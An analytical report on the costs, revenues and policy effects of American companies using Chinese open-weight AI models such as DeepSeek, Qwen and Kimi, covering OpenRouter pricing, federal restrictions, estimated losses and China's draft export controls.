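A company that uses a billion tokens a month would pay about $470 for closed models, nearly all of them American, and $47 for open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The saving of about $420 a month would hardly justify a day of an engineer's time. A company that uses a thousand times as much would save about $5 million a year.

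The tenfold difference overstates what most companies would save by switching. The token shares seem to include free use, which makes open models look cheaper than they are for paying customers. The two groups of models also do different jobs. On OpenRouter, a token of fresh input costs on average nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and a token of output costs 28 times as much. Suppose an agent's billion tokens are 90% cached input, 9% fresh input and 1% output, while a chatbot's are 75% fresh input and 25% output. With a cached token as the unit of price, the averages are

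agent: 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 28 = 1.9

chatbot: 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 28 = 13.

The chatbot's billion tokens would cost almost seven times as much even at the same list prices.

Among the most capable models, the difference is much smaller. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses prices from August, puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Against Anthropic's Fable 5, it reports a two-point gap at 30% of the price. At that ratio, work that costs $1,000 a month on Fable 5 would cost about $300 on the open model, if both needed the same number of tokens.

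The low prices may not last. On August 16 DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, which Mozilla calls the first such increase by an open developer. DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter kept growing in the autumn, but the company had released new models by then, so the growth is weak evidence of how customers would respond to higher prices alone.

### Why some companies use the models and others avoid them

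The House committees say Chinese models attract users because they are cheap, free to customise and close in performance to the best closed models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, gave similar reasons in October 2025, when he said the company relied heavily on Qwen and called it good, fast and cheap. A support assistant answers many similar questions, so a modest model trained further on past cases may do nearly as well as an expensive general one.

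DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That implies at least $125,000 in computing costs, none of which went to the developers. According to Smalley, the three companies in the House inquiry used Chinese models for jobs including customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

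Anysphere had another reason to build Composer 2 on Moonshot's model, though this is an inference. Its Cursor editor competes with coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anysphere also buys models from both companies. Using a base model it can download and train makes Anysphere less dependent on these competitors and saves it the cost of training one from scratch.

The House Select Committee on China overstated the dependence in most of the uses described when it announced the inquiry's results with a headline about American companies becoming "addicted" to Chinese models. An OpenRouter customer can switch models in a minute, though DoorDash had one model that was hard to replace.

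Some companies avoid DeepSeek's app but use its model weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let employees use the app because of data going to China and the risk of propaganda. Microsoft was also selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, which is consistent with at least the data concern, since a model running there does not need to send data to China.

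It is hard to tell how many companies avoid Chinese weights. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of North American respondents named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, about as many as named computing costs. Developers who had stopped using open models were no more likely to mention compliance than those still using them, but they were more likely to report trouble operating the models. The questions covered open models in general, so the results don't distinguish concern about China from other concerns, such as protecting patient records.

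### Use that brings in no money

A developer normally earns money when customers use its app or buy access to its API. Customers who use the free weights instead pay an American cloud to run them, or pay for the hardware and electricity to run them on their own computers. OpenRouter often offers the same open model from several hosts, so not all the money spent on "DeepSeek" there goes to DeepSeek.

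The amounts are modest in any case. OpenRouter does not publish its total spending in dollars, but 250 trillion tokens a week at $0.14 per million would be worth

250,000,000 × $0.14 = $35 million.

The true figure is probably lower, because some tokens are free. About a quarter, or $9 million a week, would go to open-weight models. According to ifeng Tech, DeepSeek's models had 31% of open-weight spending over the year, which would be about $3 million a week for DeepSeek and the other hosts that run its models. DeepSeek had 46% of open-weight tokens, so its tokens cost less than the average for open-weight models.

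Chinese models earn money on harder work. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen Qian, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1% of spending on software implementation, the most lucrative task on OpenRouter. Only Claude Opus 5.5 received more, with 22%. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, therefore has more paying business to lose than comparing its token count with DeepSeek's far larger one would suggest.

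American developers still earn much more overall. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes this to their closed models, which customers must pay to use. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion in August. At $35 million a week, OpenRouter's total for all developers and hosts would be less than $2 billion a year.

In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, MiniMax reported revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, more than 70% of it from outside mainland China. Most of the revenue came from consumer apps, which federal purchasing rules do not affect. Zhipu earned most of its revenue in China. These figures are from 2025, and the market has grown enormously since. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the leading Chinese developers as making heavy losses and relying on state funds, state-owned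 shareholders and subsidised computing. Losing an American contract is therefore unlikely to decide whether such companies survive.

Chinese developers are starting to ask some users of their weights for payment. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 are free for users of any size, but Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to models to negotiate with Moonshot. That should include a large host such as Fireworks but probably not Airbnb, which uses models to serve its guests rather than selling access. If other developers copy this licence, they will begin to earn money from private use on American clouds, and exclusion will cost them more than it does now. New terms would not apply to older models that companies have already downloaded under the free licences.

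### An estimate of the direct loss

No agency publishes what it would have spent on Chinese models without the restrictions. The loss to the developers can be written as

loss = *S* × *m* × *c* × *d*,

where *S* is yearly federal spending on AI, *m* is the share that pays for the use of models (as opposed to staff, hardware and custom software), *c* is the share of that business Chinese models would win, and *d* is the share of the resulting payments that reaches the developer. Stanford's AI Index counted about $3.3 billion in federal AI contracts for 2022. Everything else in the table is an assumption.

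| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI spending, *S* | $3.3 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Share for use of models, *m* | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share Chinese models would win, *c* | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Share that reaches the developer, *d* | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Yearly loss | $0.3 million | $10 million | $360 million |

The range is very wide, and the high case is hard to believe. An agency that wanted a Chinese model would almost certainly run it on an American cloud, so *d* should be small unless licences like Kimi K3's become common. The share *c* should also be small, because officials have reasons to avoid Chinese suppliers even when no rule requires it. American companies have also sold to agencies at prices so low that there is little revenue to compete for. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots at one dollar for the first year.

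These figures are for all Chinese developers combined, under a complete federal ban. The 2026 DHS order names only DeepSeek, and many agencies had already blocked its app, so the order probably cost DeepSeek far less than $10 million in direct federal business.

### Contractors, banks and robot makers

The indirect loss could be larger, because federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers and some will probably drop DeepSeek for all their customers, not just the government.

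A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. More than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States in 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. If Americans account for half of the $3 million a week spent there on DeepSeek's models, and contractors for a fifth of the American part, contractors spend

$3 million × 0.5 × 0.2 = $0.3 million a week,

or about $16 million a year. That is the most that hosts and DeepSeek together could lose on OpenRouter if every contractor stopped using the models for all purposes. DeepSeek also sells access directly, and other hosts are large, so the total could be several times higher. On the other hand, big defence contractors are probably less inclined than startups to use DeepSeek in the first place.

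No general order bars banks, insurers and hospitals from using Chinese models. Some may treat the federal exclusion as a warning anyway, since a bank that suffered a breach would not want to explain to its regulator why it had kept software that the government had excluded. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The survey results point to compliance work as a more ordinary obstacle. Mozilla notes that closed models come with security certifications and health-privacy terms as standard, while a company running downloaded weights has to arrange these itself. An American cloud provider can supply much of this for a Chinese model too.

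Alibaba would lose almost no direct revenue if American robot makers switched away from Qwen, because those companies use the free weights. Chinese robot makers have more sales at risk. If the FCC keeps Unitree's robots off the market, Unitree loses several thousand dollars or more on each sale it would have made.

Losing users can still hurt a developer that gives its weights away. Engineers who learn Qwen at one company may choose it at the next, and their improvements and complaints help Alibaba build better models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that the side with more users will also have more influence over technical standards. Wide use may also bring Alibaba cloud contracts, though probably few in the United States. Nobody has put a credible dollar value on these benefits.

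### After the October order became public

Use of DeepSeek on OpenRouter did not visibly fall after DHS filed its notice on October 19. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of the platform's 172 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11. DeepSeek still ranked first in the week to October 25, with a newer version of the same model, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In the week to November 22, the two versions together processed about 80 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 38%, up from 24% six weeks earlier.

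These figures are weak evidence that the order had no effect on American companies. The new version would have attracted customers with or without the order, and OpenRouter's totals are worldwide. If federal contractors made up 2% of DeepSeek's traffic and all of them left, it would lose about 1.6 trillion tokens a week. The newer version alone gained about 9 trillion in the week to November 22, so the loss would not be visible in the totals.

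October is also a doubtful starting point, because the order was released on July 24, according to its cover, and agencies may have acted then. There is no sign of a drop in use over the summer either, since DeepSeek overtook Google on August 3 as the most-used developer on OpenRouter by number of requests. A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would track a sample of American contractors and compare them with similar companies that have no federal business.

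The data show that the order has not reduced DeepSeek's general popularity, but it did not need to if its purpose was to protect civilian agencies.

### American open-weight substitutes

A company that gives up a Chinese model has three main choices: pay for a closed American model, run an American open-weight model, or use a model from a third country such as France. An American open-weight model is closest to what companies like Airbnb have now, because they can still customise it and run it where they like.

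American open-weight models trail Chinese ones, but by less than some recent figures suggest. The House report ranked six Chinese models ahead of the best American one, but that was before Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a better American model, on December 1. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a single index of capability to measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones on December 3. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

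| Model | Score | Days behind closed models on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed, American) | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight, Chinese) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight, American) | 323 | 177 |

By this measure, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. A company that switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo would get a model about as good as the best closed model of early June. Many businesses were happy with such models then, so switching would not hurt them much.

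The lag in days depends on release dates as well as quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. The next American or Chinese release could change the ranking. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The index doesn't show whether Ergo is as cheap to run or as easy to adapt as the Chinese models. A company that uses a small Qwen model to sort support tickets doesn't need anything as large as Ergo, so its choice depends on which small models American developers offer. The House committees consider the American selection uncompetitive at the prices companies want. But Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among OpenRouter's nine most-used models in the week to November 22, so American open models already have some users.

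If better substitutes were available, American companies would lose less by excluding Chinese models, while Chinese developers would lose more because they would find it harder to win those users back.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing could also make Chinese models scarcer. On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving large models, agents and computing clusters. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) gives the ministry's reasons, including the risk that someone will use AI to write malicious code and attack sensitive systems. The ministry says the proposal is not aimed at any country.

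China's controls on AI, chip and solar power exports were open for public comment until November 15, although the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, makes them sound final. One requirement took effect immediately. Exporters had to register certain technology transfers from October 16, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story.

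The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so the controls would not apply to the Qwen and DeepSeek weights that American companies have today. It also exempts access through an API, website or app. The controls would cover models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad, with a simplified licence for open-source exports. A developer might therefore need permission before publishing the weights of its next model.

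How much this matters depends on how freely the ministry grants those licences. The ministry says most AI technologies will remain freely exportable, and China's government wants its open models to be influential abroad, so nearly all licences may be approved. But Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If officials held back only the best models, American users would keep their current ones but gradually fall further behind.

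The draft favours APIs over downloadable weights, which is worse for American security because an API sends customers' data to the developer and earns it money, while downloaded weights do neither. If China restricted new weights and left APIs open, an American company that wanted the latest Kimi would have to send its prompts to Moonshot or to a host that Moonshot had approved. Otherwise it would have to stay with older weights or switch to an American model.
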